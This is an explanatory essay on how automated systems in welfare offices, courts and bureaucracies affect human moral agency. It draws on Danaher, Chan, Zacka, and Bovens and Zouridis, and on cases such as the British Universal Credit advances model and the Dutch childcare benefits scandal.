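# Automated Courts, Politics and Bureaucracy, and Human Moral Agency

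## What moral agency is and which public decisions machines now make

Courts, legislatures and public agencies make binding decisions about who receives a benefit, who goes to prison and what the law is. For most of history people made these decisions themselves, and someone who lost could ask another person to explain and defend the result. Software now sorts applications, predicts which are fraudulent, finds precedents for judges and drafts text for officials to sign. Philosophers, lawyers and scholars of public administration disagree about how this affects the people who used to decide. Much of their disagreement concerns moral agency, the capacity to understand moral reasons, act on them and answer for what one does. In 2017 the philosopher John Danaher argued in *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency* that reliance on machines will make people less like moral agents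 and more like "moral patients", who passively receive benefits that others secure.

A British welfare payment shows why the question is hard. Universal Credit is the main British benefit for people of working age. New claimants who cannot wait for their first payment may ask for an advance of up to its estimated amount. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a December 2025 public record from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), describes a machine-learning model that estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent. If the risk looks high, an employee reviews the file and approves or declines the advance. A claimant who is declined may ask again, and the benefit claim itself continues, but this week's rent may go unpaid. Peter Schofield (2025), the department's most senior official, told Parliament in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* that staff had rejected around 7,000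 flagged requests over three years.

The department says that the employee exercised the moral judgement in such a refusal, and there is some evidence for this. The employee sees no risk score and does not know that the model sent the file, because the department mixes the model's referrals with a randomly chosen control group. That makes it hard to defer to the model. Staff also do not simply refuse every claim they are sent. The fairness assessment in DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) found that the model flagged some age groups more often than claimants aged 35 to 44, but that staff were less likely to refuse people in those groups once flagged. According to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, these were people aged 45 and over. Since the employees did not know the scores, the difference presumably came from what they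 read in the files.

But the employee judged only the file on the desk. Other people decided how high a score had to be before anyone looked at a request, and some requests go through automatically without anyone judging them. The model learned from the outcomes of earlier requests. Several people therefore each made part of the moral judgement in this refusal, at different times, and perhaps only one of them saw the claimant's circumstances.

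### Knowledge, control and four senses of agency

Philosophers usually set two conditions for holding a person responsible for an action. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Rudy-Hiller, 2022) describes them as each necessary and together sufficient. The control condition requires that the person had adequate control or freedom in acting. The knowledge condition requires a state of mind that makes it proper to hold the person accountable. Both go back to Aristotle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, he held that a voluntary action must originate in the agent and that the agent must be aware of what she is bringing about.

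These conditions apply to single actions. Danaher uses them to define a moral agent as a being who understands moral rules and values and can regulate its conduct by them. The knowledge condition therefore requires both moral understanding, which a competent adult carries from case to case, and knowledge of the case at hand, which depends on the information others give her. Philosophers dispute whether agency also requires free will or consciousness. Danaher sets this dispute aside, and it matters little for public administration, where the officials are ordinary adults, who count as moral agents on any of these theories.

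A person can meet one of the two conditions, control and knowledge, without meeting the other. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) examined the Dutch childcare benefits system, in which a model sent the riskiest-looking applications to a civil servant, who could label them fraudulent but received no information about why the score was high. The civil servant had control but lacked part of the relevant knowledge, and how much was missing depends on what the rest of the file revealed. A caseworker might instead know everything relevant, including that a refusal is a mistake, but use software that gives her no way to change it.

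A second complication is that "moral agency" can refer to four things: status (counting as a moral agent), capacity (having the abilities a moral agent needs), opportunity (having occasions to use them) and exercise (using them).

Status is the hardest to lose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, certain powers and capacities qualify someone as a responsible agent in general, so a person who keeps those capacities keeps the status. She can still lose other people's recognition of it. If a court wrongly declares the caseworker incapable of managing her own affairs, her colleagues may stop asking her to account for anything, although she reasons as well as before and still makes moral choices every day.

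Suppose instead that an illness damages her understanding and nobody at the office notices. She still receives files, and everyone still holds her answerable. She has lost capacity and therefore also exercise, since she cannot use an ability she lacks.

If her office installs software that settles every file, she loses the opportunity to judge them. She could still judge them well, and everyone would agree that she is a responsible adult, but no file reaches her. Kittle points out in *On General and Non-General Abilities* that having an ability of this sort does not entail having an opportunity to use it. Without the opportunity, she does not exercise the ability either, at least not at work. Finally, she may have the ability, the files and full authority over them, but fail to exercise her ability because she signs each one unread.

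Danaher accepts that people will probably always keep the status of moral agents. His claim is about the other senses of moral agency, and he compares agency to a muscle that wastes away without use. It is therefore true that no machine can take away humans' status as moral agents, but this doesn't contradict his claim.

The human officials with whom automated offices are compared were never free to act solely on their own moral judgment. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, describe an old bargain in which civil servants subordinate their personal morality to their office and in return carry little or no blame for decisions that follow the rules. They keep discretion, which lets them choose among the decisions a rule permits. Schmitz and Bryson think bureaucracy depends on this discretion because nobody can write instructions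 for every case. They also deny that AI must dissolve responsibility. Where it does, they blame choices in the design of the technology and of the institution that deploys it.

### Three kinds of system

In the oldest kind of system, someone writes a rule by hand and the system applies it to every file. The Dutch tax authorities automated the granting, paying and reclaiming of childcare benefits, and they relied on fixed thresholds when they pursued parents for repayment. If a parent they had labelled a fraudster owed more than €3,000, the authorities by default added the label "deliberate intent or gross negligence". Amnesty International found that they did so without any verification, and that the label prevented parents from repaying in instalments. The authorities were judging a parent's state of mind by the size of a debt. A clerk with a checklist could have applied the same threshold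 with the same result, so automation is only part of the problem. One advantage of hand-coded rules is that anyone who obtains them can read them.

Predictive models learn from past cases instead of applying a condition that someone wrote. An algorithm finds the features that went with fraud or error in old files and scores new files by how closely they resemble those cases. The British advances model works this way, and so did the Dutch model that selected applications for review. Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine* found that the French social security system flags more than 100,000 people a year for special investigations, in which controllers may visit homes unannounced and question the neighbours. Nearly seven in ten of them are flagged because of a high risk score. Designers still make morally significant choices in such systems. For example, somebody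 had to include "Dutch citizenship: yes/no" among the Dutch model's risk factors.

Language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, generate text, so they can also write the reasons for a decision, ready to sign, which a risk score leaves to the official. US federal judges have been trying language models for jury instructions, procedural histories and questions to ask at hearings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026). One magistrate judge used an AI tool during a hearing to research a point that had just come up.

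The language models of 2026 can read a case file and write a complete draft ruling with reasons, so the ability to produce a judgment no longer limits what courts could delegate to machines, though the drafts may contain errors. In *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), a judge describes a law clerk who asked an AI tool for a legal memo out of curiosity. Ten of the 11 cases the memo cited did not exist. The judge did not know which tool it was, so the example is weak evidence about the best current systems. Jaitley and colleagues add that products with access to a database of real cases can reduce invented citations, but that other errors, such as misstating what a case decided, are harder to eliminate. A busy judge is also less likely to catch these errors, because the cited case is real.

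### Three degrees of human involvement

Each of these systems can be set up in three ways, which differ in how much they leave to a person. In the first, the machine gives advice and nothing happens until a person decides. In the second, the machine's result takes effect unless a person overrides it, so inaction counts as agreement. In the third, no person is involved. The second can become much like the third without any change in the rules if the person who can override the result has no time to read the file or lacks the information to question it.

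A single system can sit at two of these points at once. In Britain, a human always decides a claimant's request for an advance if the model flags it, while other requests can go through automatically. The Dutch authorities likewise approved low-scoring applications automatically. This makes sense, since few people want a human to review an approval, but it means that officials see only the cases the model flags as suspicious.

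A decision is automated, in the sense used here, if software determines its content, whether or not a person formally signs it. Amnesty International's glossary instead reserves "automated" for systems in which no human takes part and calls the rest "semi-automated". That distinction is less useful for questions about moral agency, because it groups an official who investigates a case afresh with one who signs whatever appears on the screen.

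### Use in agencies and courts in 2025 and 2026

No government publishes a count of automated decisions in that sense. The closest substitute is the US federal inventory of AI uses, which agencies fill in themselves. For 2025 it lists more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies, up 69% from the year before, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). The Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) starts from a lower 2024 figure and puts the growth at 105%. Neither percentage reliably shows what changed inside the agencies. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, which a spokeswoman attributed to fuller reporting, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The inventory also mixes plans, pilots and retired systems with working ones. By the Global Government Forum's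 count, agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of the 3,611 uses. The inventory leaves out defense and intelligence entirely.

Most of these uses assist staff in some way. The label "high-impact" helps identify those that come closer to deciding, because agencies must apply it when AI output is "the principal basis" for a consequential outcome. Brookings counts 445 such uses, or 12.3% of the inventory. In 2024, under the previous administration, 16.5% of uses met a wider test that included systems that "control or significantly influence" outcomes. Some of the difference arose because agencies downgraded 32 uses between the two years, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. For more than half of the 32, agencies said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

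Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop that the test was "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the earlier policy, said it is often hard to tell whether AI is the principal basis for a decision, but much easier to tell whether it is part of the process at all. The British advances model is an example. An employee makes every refusal, so the score is arguably not the principal basis for any of them, but most of those files would never have reached the employee without it. The figure of 445 therefore probably understates how often software shapes an outcome. However, it also includes systems that are not yet running, and it counts each system as one "use", whether it handles a dozen cases a year or a million.

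Inventories of this kind miss almost all chatbot use. Eric Ueland, a senior budget official, said that more than three quarters of the large federal agencies had each deployed at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees in 2025. An inventory entry does not show how often those employees ask the chatbot what to do with a particular file.

Predictive models used in individual cases can be rare even in a large department. In July 2025 the DWP described the advances model as the only machine-learning model it was running at scale. The 7,000 refusals over three years are few compared with the 1.4 million advances the department paid to new claimants in 2024–25 alone. In elected politics, the cases that have drawn attention are of a different type, such as AI-drafted laws and Albania's AI minister. The US inventory covers only the executive branch, so it leaves out legislatures.

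For courts the best figures come from Jaitley and colleagues, who emailed a random sample of 502 active US federal judges in December 2025 and received 112 replies. More than 60% of those who replied had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. They mostly used it to find and read things:

| What judges said they use AI for | Share of 110 judges |
|---|---|
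| Legal research | 30.0% |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% |
| Editing documents filed in cases | 2.7% |
| Drafting documents filed in cases | 1.8% |
| Making decisions | 1.8% |

The last figure represents two judges, and the survey did not include a question about what they meant. Only 22% of those surveyed responded, so the true share could easily be higher or lower, and a judge who lets software decide cases has reason not to mention it. State courts are harder to measure. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* reported that every judge in a National Center for State Courts study used generative AI, but the study had selected early adopters. It therefore shows what judges use the tools for, such as summarising long filings and drafting text, but not how many judges use them.

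The low figures for deciding are good evidence that federal judges had not handed over their judgments to AI by the end of 2025, but weaker evidence that AI does not influence those judgments. Legal research determines which precedents a judge reads, and a judge who never sees the most relevant case cannot weigh it. Judges also depend on clerks. While 30% of judges reported using AI for research themselves, 39.8% reported that others in their chambers did. About a fifth of judges formally prohibit AI in chambers, and about a quarter have no official policy. Some judges said they did not know what their staff used AI for.

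## The argument that automated government suppresses moral agency

Danaher argues from two premises in an article published online in 2017 and in print in 2019. The first is that anything that threatens to suppress people's moral agency, and to bring out their moral patiency instead, threatens some of the foundational values of our civilisation. The second is that there is good reason to think current and future trends in robotics and AI will do this. The conclusion is that there is good reason to think these trends threaten some of those values. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

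The argument applies even to machines that are neither hostile nor especially intelligent. Danaher gives the example of the animated film *WALL-E*, in which robots fly a spaceship and feed and entertain its human passengers. The robots seem to care about the passengers, who have become so used to this help that they do nothing for themselves. Danaher regards the film as satire, but he thinks useful machines could have a milder version of the same effect on real people.

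### Which kind of moral agency the argument is about

Danaher uses "moral patient" to mean a being to whom others owe moral duties but who does not set and pursue its own moral goals. Ordinary adults are both agents and patients. Most philosophers treat agency and patiency as statuses that a being either has or lacks, so for them it makes no sense to say that someone has become less of an agent. Danaher does not expect people to lose either status, but he argues that the qualities behind them can become more or less prominent in a person's life. For example, a student who reads the philosopher Peter Singer on charity, tests the arguments and then reorganises her life around giving expresses her agency to a high degree, while a small child expresses very little.

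The argument therefore depends on the exercise of moral agency, one of the term's four senses. People may exercise it less because they lose the opportunity or the willingness to do so. Losing the capacity would be a further harm, but Danaher's conclusion can be true without it. When software takes over all of a caseworker's files, she exercises less moral agency from the first day, even if her judgement never declines.

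This makes the second premise easier to establish, since Danaher doesn't have to show that people's abilities decline. But it makes the first premise harder to defend, because he has to explain why unused agency is a serious loss when the person still has it.

### Why agency might be a foundational value

His three reasons support the first premise to different degrees. One comes from virtue ethics, which began with the ancient Greeks and holds that a good life consists in developing traits such as courage, honesty and temperance. People develop these traits by acting, so this reason applies directly to the exercise of moral agency.

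Danaher also appeals to liberal democracy. He says that it is wrong for a liberal state to coerce citizens because they have the capacity for moral agency, and that social contract theories base political authority on citizens' exercise of this capacity. The point about coercion doesn't help him much, because someone who lets software run her life still has the capacity, so coercing her is as wrong as before. Danaher adds that rights to liberty will seem less important if agency declines. That may be true, since people who rarely use a freedom might not bother to defend it, but it is a prediction about public opinion and would need empirical evidence.

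His last reason is that much of moral progress has consisted in recognising the agency of people whose agency others had denied, above all slaves and women. They had always had the capacity, but lacked recognition and opportunities such as voting and holding office. If public offices lose their moral content, the people who fought to be admitted to them will have won less than they hoped. This is probably the best of the three reasons for worrying about government in particular. The comparison is imperfect, though, because software that replaced everyone's judgement would not single out one group as unfit to judge.

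### Work, government and personal life

To support the second premise, Danaher divides agency into four capacities: taking in information, processing it, acting on it and learning. Engineers design robots and AI to supplement or replace one or more of these. Self-driving cars are meant to replace all four in driving, an activity in which people exercise moral agency, for instance by taking care not to hurt anyone.

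Danaher does not think that the loss of driving would matter much, because people who lose agency in one domain can recover it in another and might even end up with more overall. His first premise must therefore refer to suppression broad enough to close all the major outlets for moral agency. Otherwise, self-driving cars alone would threaten civilisation. He tries to show that three of these outlets could close.

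Danaher begins with work, through which people meet each other's needs, support their families and develop virtues. He expects automation to massively reduce the number of human workers. A basic income would replace their wages, but he calls it "in some ways, an agency-denying solution", because people would receive the money without having produced anything. He also accepts that many jobs are miserable and that having to earn a living can restrict agency. Unemployment could therefore be good for moral agency, if people had somewhere more important to use it.

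People without jobs might naturally turn to politics, law and bureaucracy, and devote themselves to improving their state. Danaher describes this as in many ways the moral ideal of the ancient Greeks. But governments are automating too. His examples are algorithms used to find tax cheats and facial recognition used to detect fraud. He thinks governments will need more such systems as the world becomes more complex, because regulators cannot easily supervise activities such as high-frequency trading without machines.

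Danaher sees "some sliver of hope" in personal life, where people could still make art, get fit and look after their relationships. But people already choose romantic partners with the help of algorithms and use devices that nudge them to exercise. He expects AI assistants to take over more of the thinking that helps people understand their own reasons and develop perseverance.

The public domain thus has a limited role in the argument. By Danaher's reasoning, automating government will not cause a civilisation-wide crisis if people keep meaningful work or keep running their own private lives. It matters most if they lose their agency in those two domains as well.

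But the idea that agency can move between domains concerns only how much agency each person exercises. Suppose software takes over sentencing from a judge, and she becomes a devoted hospice volunteer. She may exercise as much moral agency as before, but nobody is now making a moral judgement about how long each offender should spend in prison. Her hospice work will not reassure anyone who thinks a person should make that judgement.

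### How a human decision could lose its moral content

Danaher anticipates the objection that people will continue to want human politicians and officials, so machines will only support them, and that better information could improve their moral decisions. He finds this view attractive and agrees that humans will keep the authority to decide, but he thinks they will have less room to exercise moral agency when they do.

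He imagines an algorithm that recommends refusing welfare to someone who could be committing fraud, and an official who follows the recommendation. The official exercises some agency by doing so. But if the official does not understand the basis of the recommendation, and is not "inclined or able" to second-guess it, he is little more than a rubber stamp. He has the authority to refuse the claim, but he has not used his understanding of right and wrong to decide whether to refuse it.

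The words "inclined or able" in Danaher's description cover two kinds of official. Some would like to question a recommendation but lack the time, the information or an option in the software to do so, and therefore have no opportunity to exercise moral agency. Others could question it but don't bother. These officials are much easier to blame, and changing the software would help only those who lack the opportunity.

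This argument is conditional, but Danaher predicts that machine learning in government will meet its conditions, because algorithms will detect patterns people could never see and make recommendations people could never challenge. This is the weakest step in his account of the public domain, because someone can challenge a recommendation without seeing the pattern behind it. If a model flags a benefit claim because it resembles old frauds involving false tenancies, an official can phone the landlord and confirm that the tenancy is real. She needs evidence of her own, time to collect it and the authority to act on it. The British staff who review requests for Universal Credit advances do not know why a file has reached them, but they can still judge what is in it.

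Danaher's prediction is more plausible for recommendations about the future. A parole official cannot check whether a prisoner will commit another crime in the next two years. If she disagrees with a risk score, she can offer only her own prediction, and if the score has usually been more accurate than her colleagues' predictions, she has a good reason to defer to it. How often officials do defer is an empirical question that Danaher's article does not settle.

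Language models complicate his first condition, that the official does not understand the rationale. In 2017 he was writing about systems that find patterns in data. A language model can give reasons for its recommendation, and an official can read them and disagree. But the reasons may not describe how the model reached its answer, and well-written reasons could make her less inclined to look further.

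The framework that Schmitz and Bryson propose for AI in bureaucracies would exclude some of what Danaher fears. They want clear lines of human accountability and staff who can verify that the AI they use works correctly. They would also keep AI out wherever it harms an agency's legitimacy or its ability to provide long-term stability. But an official could verify that a model works correctly and still exercise little moral agency. For example, she might confirm that it applied a threshold accurately but have no say in whether the threshold is fair.

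Danaher does not believe that this outcome is inevitable. He considers the objection that people can shape technology to protect their agency, and says he would like to agree. But he is doubtful because governments automate for accuracy, efficiency and lower costs, which nearly everyone values. He therefore disagrees with Schmitz and Bryson less than it first appears. They think that good design can preserve human responsibility, and he is less confident that governments will choose designs that preserve moral agency.

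### Whose agency is at stake

Danaher concludes that "we" will let the robots do the work and occasionally click a button to implement what they recommend. But in government only officials click the button. Most people never sentence anyone or decide a benefit claim, so automation cannot take these decisions away from them.

In 2023, government employees made up an average of 18.4% of workers in OECD countries, which are mostly rich. The share was 30.1% in Norway and below 10% in Chile, Japan and Korea. The people who decide cases must be a much smaller group, since some countries count most of their teachers and health workers as government employees. But the figure leaves out private contractors, some of whom make decisions for governments. It shows only that public decision-makers would be a minority of workers, and a smaller minority of adults, even on a generous count.

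These figures also show no sign that software has reduced the government workforce. Public employment grew by 1.6% a year between 2019 and 2023, while total employment grew by 1.1%. This doesn't count against Danaher's argument, because an official who only approves recommendations is still counted as employed.

Other citizens take part in government mainly by voting. Nearly every adult citizen of a democracy may vote, but each voter has a tiny share in choosing who governs. Jurors have far more responsibility, since a few people decide whether a defendant is guilty. However, many legal systems don't use juries, and many people in those that do never serve on one. Citizens can also campaign, join parties and stand for office, though most don't do much of this. For most people, then, public life was never a major way to exercise moral agency.

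This reveals a gap in the second step. In his 2017 article, Danaher pictures people who have lost their jobs and want to improve their political institutions, but his examples come from tax enforcement and welfare administration. Automating a benefits office restricts the caseworkers, but an unemployed person can still campaign for more generous benefits. Machines would close the public domain to citizens only if they settled what the law should be as well as how to apply it, so that persuading a politician achieved nothing. Danaher does mention policy recommendations that nobody can challenge, and he had argued separately in 2016 that decision-making loses legitimacy when citizens cannot understand it or take part in it.

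Deciding claims is the caseworkers' work, so for them Danaher's first two domains are the same. They lose one outlet for moral agency, and he would count that loss twice if he listed them among both the displaced workers and the excluded citizens.

Officials' moral agency matters to everyone else, even though officials are few. Schmitz and Bryson draw on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who argues that a public service benefits from employing people with different moral dispositions, because they correct and complement each other. They also cite Vredenburgh's argument that widespread use of AI systems with identical dispositions would endanger this variety. This concern differs from Danaher's, and it gives the public a reason to protect officials' judgement even if the officials would happily give it up.

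### Chan's reply

In *The rise of artificial intelligence and the crisis of moral passivity*, the philosopher Chan (2020) objects to what Danaher says about work and personal life. Chan restates the part of Danaher's argument about politics, law and bureaucracy but does not dispute it.

On work, Chan argues that Danaher has to show that the machines would be friendly, or at least neutral. Robots that could replace every worker could replace soldiers and police officers, so they could attack people. If they did, people would have to fight back, which would involve a great deal of moral agency. If the robots won, the problem would be extinction rather than passivity. Chan also suspects a trade-off, since a machine creative enough to do every job might be able to consider aims of its own, including hostile ones.

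This objection is weaker than it looks, because mass unemployment does not require a machine that can do everything. In FUTURES Podcast's *Cyborg or Virtual Utopia?*, an interview about his later book, Danaher describes many narrow systems that each take over particular tasks. None would need aims of its own. The objection has gained some force since then because, as Schmitz and Bryson observe, the AI industry is producing increasingly general-purpose systems and presenting them as agents. Even so, the robot attack Chan describes is a separate danger, and its possibility gives no reason to think that peaceful automation would leave moral agency intact.

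Chan's objection about personal life is better. Danaher shows that AI assistants will tempt people to hand over their decisions, but not that most people will give in. Chan cites Robert Nozick's "experience machine", an imaginary device that would give a person any experiences she liked for the rest of her life. Many readers say they would refuse to plug in because they want to live their own lives and have real character traits. Chan thinks many would refuse to depend heavily on AI assistants for the same reasons, and that it is up to Danaher to show otherwise.

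The comparison is limited because using Nozick's machine requires one enormous decision, whereas someone who starts using an AI assistant makes a series of small ones, such as letting it answer an email, and none of these feels like giving up control of her life. Chan concedes that people who intend to resist might still give in when tested. But Danaher gives no evidence in the article that most of them will, so he has not shown that people will stop exercising agency in the third domain. People who lose agency in government could then exercise it in private life instead, so the general crisis would not follow even if he is right about government.

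Chan's objection that people will resist the temptation to defer is harder to extend to officials. A person who dislikes her AI assistant can turn it off, but a caseworker usually has to use the software her department has installed, and her manager may expect her to keep up with colleagues who accept every recommendation.

### Danaher's later position

Danaher (2019), in *Automation and Utopia*, is much more positive about the first domain, work. He argues that work is bad for most people most of the time and that society should hasten its automation, but he remains worried about automating life outside work. His own summary of the book lists five threats to human flourishing. One is that machines will turn people into moral patients. The others are that machines block achievement, make the world more opaque, distract people, and manipulate and dominate them.

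These views are consistent with the 2017 article if people can exercise their agency in something better than work. But judges and caseworkers are paid employees, so a general policy of hastening the end of paid work would seem to include their jobs. In the FUTURES Podcast interview, Danaher names politics, bureaucratic management and policing among the areas where humans are becoming obsolete. He also says that automation threatens meaning because it cuts the link between what people do and what happens in the world. That link is unusually strong in a courtroom, where a few words from a judge can send someone to prison.

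Danaher's preferred future is a "virtual utopia", in which people spend their time on games and other absorbing activities, some of them in computer simulations. Pitts, in a review of *Automation and Utopia*, quotes his claim that this would allow "the highest expressions of human agency, virtue, and talent", and explains that the stakes would be relatively low. People would still exercise moral agency, since they can be honest or cruel to each other in a game, and Danaher holds that moral constraints would still apply. Yet someone or something would have to run the courts and pay out the basic income that the book favours. If machines did that, people would be passive recipients in their dealings with the state, however active they were in their games. Danaher had already raised this objection to a basic income in 2017.

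Danaher's most direct later statement about handing moral decisions to machines, *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), is more favourable to doing so. A responsibility gap occurs when an automated system causes harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible. Danaher argues that some of these gaps are welcome, although most writers want to close them. His reason is that some choices are tragic, meaning that two moral obligations conflict and meeting either one wrongs someone. A doctor who can save only one of two dying patients faces such a choice. Making these choices distresses people, and others often blame them unfairly afterwards. A machine could choose without suffering, provided that it is reliable and takes account of the competing values.

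Danaher says that many public decisions about scarce resources, such as how to divide money between hospitals, are tragic in this sense. He therefore now thinks that reducing human agency in government is sometimes worthwhile. This qualifies the 2017 argument without abandoning it, since he still counts the "corrosion or atrophy of moral agency" as a drawback of delegation and wants people to weigh it against other considerations case by case.

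The exception does not obviously cover his own example of the welfare claimant. Whether she committed fraud is a question of fact, and an official can investigate it properly without wronging anyone. A tragic choice arises earlier, when someone decides how many honest claimants the office may delay to catch a single dishonest one.

Delegation also leaves people some moral agency, since someone has to decide to delegate. The philosopher Di Nucci argues that hospital managers who let a machine allocate their budget are as responsible for the result as if they had allocated it themselves. Danaher replies that a decision to delegate can be blameless even when the result harms someone, much as two parties can reasonably agree to accept an arbitrator's ruling before they know what it is. On either view, the managers make one moral decision about the method instead of many about particular treatments.

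Designing the machine requires moral decisions as well. Danaher discusses the risk scores that some American courts use in deciding whether to release a defendant on bail. Researchers have shown that such a score cannot satisfy every reasonable standard of fairness at once. Judges who rely on their own impressions can be vague about which standard they are applying, but a system that scores every defendant will meet some standards and fail others, and its designers can find out which.

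## How automation moves discretion from caseworkers to system designers

The designers of a bail score take over a choice that judges used to make one defendant at a time. System designers have similarly taken over choices in welfare, tax and student finance, where caseworkers once had a great deal of discretion. Whether designers have also taken on the caseworkers' moral agency depends on what the caseworkers did with that discretion.

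### What caseworkers do when the rules run out

Zacka, a political theorist on whom Schmitz and Bryson draw, spent eight months as a receptionist at an anti-poverty agency in the northeastern United States. There he studied street-level bureaucrats, the public employees who deal with people directly and decide their cases. According to the philosopher Sager, in *Book Review*, Zacka used his observations to attack the "compliance model" of bureaucracy, in which elected representatives choose the goals and officials carry them out without adding values of their own.

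Officials have to use judgment, because directives are often vague and no rule covers every case. Suppose a claimant who misses an appointment "without good reason" loses a week's benefit. One claimant's bus broke down, another stayed home with a coughing child, and another forgot. The legislature could publish a list of good reasons that included a child's illness, but somebody would still have to decide whether a cough counts as an illness.

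Officials also have to decide how to treat people while applying the rule. Zacka (2018), in *When the State Meets the Street*, argues that they should at least be efficient, fair, responsive to individual needs and respectful. These demands conflict. A caseworker who spends an hour helping a confused man with his form responds to his needs but makes everyone behind him in the queue wait. Her manual probably doesn't specify how long she should spend with him.

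Zacka thinks officials under this pressure often develop one of three fixed dispositions, which he calls pathologies. Indifferent officials hide behind the rules and ignore differences between clients. Enforcers focus on catching people who abuse the system, and become harsh towards those who don't. Caregivers devote themselves to particular clients, whom they may patronise, and give less time to others with equally good claims. Ehrett, another reviewer of Zacka's book, points out that each pathology exaggerates something an official ought to do, such as avoiding favouritism, protecting public money or caring about clients. Zacka recommends that officials examine their own leanings, compare new cases with familiar ones and answer to colleagues whose dispositions differ from theirs.

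Sager objects that these dispositions may be rational responses to an underfunded and unjust organisation, in which case reforming the organisation matters more than improving its employees' character. He also wonders whether Zacka would have reached the same conclusions in a prison or an immigration agency. Fieldwork in one place is good evidence that discretion involves moral judgement, but it can't show how often officials judge well, and a claimant whose case goes to an enforcer on a bad day might reasonably prefer that a computer decide it.

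### From the counter to the computer

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how officials at the Dutch student grants office once decided whether each applicant was gifted and poor enough for a grant, and how much to pay. Most officials knew their students and sometimes rang to ask how they were getting on. But they could also give a woman less than a man on the grounds that she could sew her own clothes. When the head of the department saw a student arrive by car, he decided the student could afford to pay for his own education.

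The office introduced computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print decisions. Printing required standard categories, and those required standard assessments, so each step towards automation led to another. By the early 1980s officials could do little except accept or reject the computer's proposal. In 1986 a new law set out the assessment in detail, and clerks who typed in application forms replaced the officials. The computer made and printed the decisions. Bovens and Zouridis call this a "screen-level bureaucracy". Once students could enter their own data, the clerks began to disappear too, and the office started to become a "system-level bureaucracy", in which nobody handles a case unless the student objects.

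Speeding fines changed faster. A Dutch police officer who stopped a driver used to choose between a warning and a ticket, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. From 1990, a computer issued most speeding drivers a fixed fine after a camera photographed their number plate, and the law no longer allowed a reduction for a missing sign.

Bovens and Zouridis compare the three kinds of organisation along these lines:

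| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of computers | Supportive | Leading | Decisive |
| Human involvement in individual cases | Full | Partial | None |
| Most important staff | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
| Discretion of those who apply the law | Ample | Little | None |

Much of this was an improvement. An official's opinions about sewing or cars no longer affected anyone's grant. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research by Groothuis and Svensson, who found that the legal quality of decisions improved greatly when expert systems fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the support was incomplete and civil servants relied on it too much.

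But translating the law into code required interpretation. The designers of the student grants system had to interpret the rules on travel expenses, and an administrative court later rejected their interpretation. A caseworker who misread the same rules would have affected only her own students. Bovens and Zouridis therefore call system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts the new equivalents of street-level bureaucrats. They think these people's choices are more like making law than applying it, and that parliament should be able to check those choices.

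Their account covers only "decision factories", which process thousands of similar cases, and they did not claim that teaching or policing would change in the same way. Automation went further in the factories. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) report in *Automated Discretion* that computers decided 77% of Dutch child benefit applications in 2014 and about 90% of the country's 11 million annual tax returns. Officials handled the rest, but fraud-risk rules and gaps in the data determined which cases reached them.

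The designers did not fully control these systems either. Both programs had grown over many years, and even IT experts could no longer separate the decision rules from the rest of the process. In two Dutch cases cited by Zouridis and colleagues, Jorna and Wagenaar found that front-line officials kept some discretion but that it became hidden. An official who cannot change a result may still be able to change how she enters the facts. This could help a deserving claimant, but her supervisor will find it hard to notice, let alone ask her to justify it.

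In 2002 Bovens and Zouridis expected automation mainly where the law has an "if this, then that" form, because a law that only lists interests for an official to weigh is much harder to code. Language models weaken this limit, since they can read a file and draft a decision under a vague standard. Some of the official's discretion would then pass to whoever writes the model's instructions and to the company that trained the model. Since only a few global providers supply such models, as Schmitz and Bryson point out, part of an agency's discretion could leave the government.

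### Where moral choices enter a system

The designers of a model that scores benefit claims for fraud must choose what it predicts. They might choose whether an investigator found fraud, because the office has records of that. But investigators find fraud only where they look, so the model's scores will partly reflect whom earlier officials suspected. The designers could instead use similar technology to predict which claimants receive less than the law entitles them to, so that the office looks for people to help.

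System designers also choose which data a model uses. The people who put Dutch citizenship into the childcare benefits model presumably thought it would improve the predictions. Even if it does, nationality can be an unfair reason to investigate someone. Leaving it out does not fully solve this problem, because an address or a family's language can give the model much of the same information.

Setting the threshold, the score above which the office acts, involves a moral judgement, as simple algebra shows. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is fraudulent, *L* the loss from paying a fraudulent claim and *H* the harm of refusing an honest one. Refusing the claim causes an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*H*, and paying it causes an expected loss of *pL*. Refusal is therefore better only if *pL* > (1 − *p*)*H*, that is, if *p* > *H*/(*H* + *L*).

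If refusing an honest claim is as bad as paying a fraudulent one, the office should refuse any claim that is more likely than not to be fraudulent. If refusing an honest claim is nine times as bad, the office should refuse only claims with more than a 90% chance of fraud. An office that sets the threshold at 60% is acting as if wrongly refusing someone were only one and a half times as bad as wrongly paying someone. Its designers may never have discussed this, and might have picked 60% because it produced a manageable number of refusals.

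Designers also decide what happens when the system is wrong. If two databases disagree about a claimant's income, designers choose whether the office keeps paying while it investigates or stops paying until she proves her case. They also decide how easily staff can undo a mistake. In the systems that Zouridis and colleagues describe, staff could not always delete a decision they had retracted, because the system had stored it as a code, so sometimes they could only add a note that it was inaccurate. Other agencies reuse such data, so the mistake could affect their decisions too.

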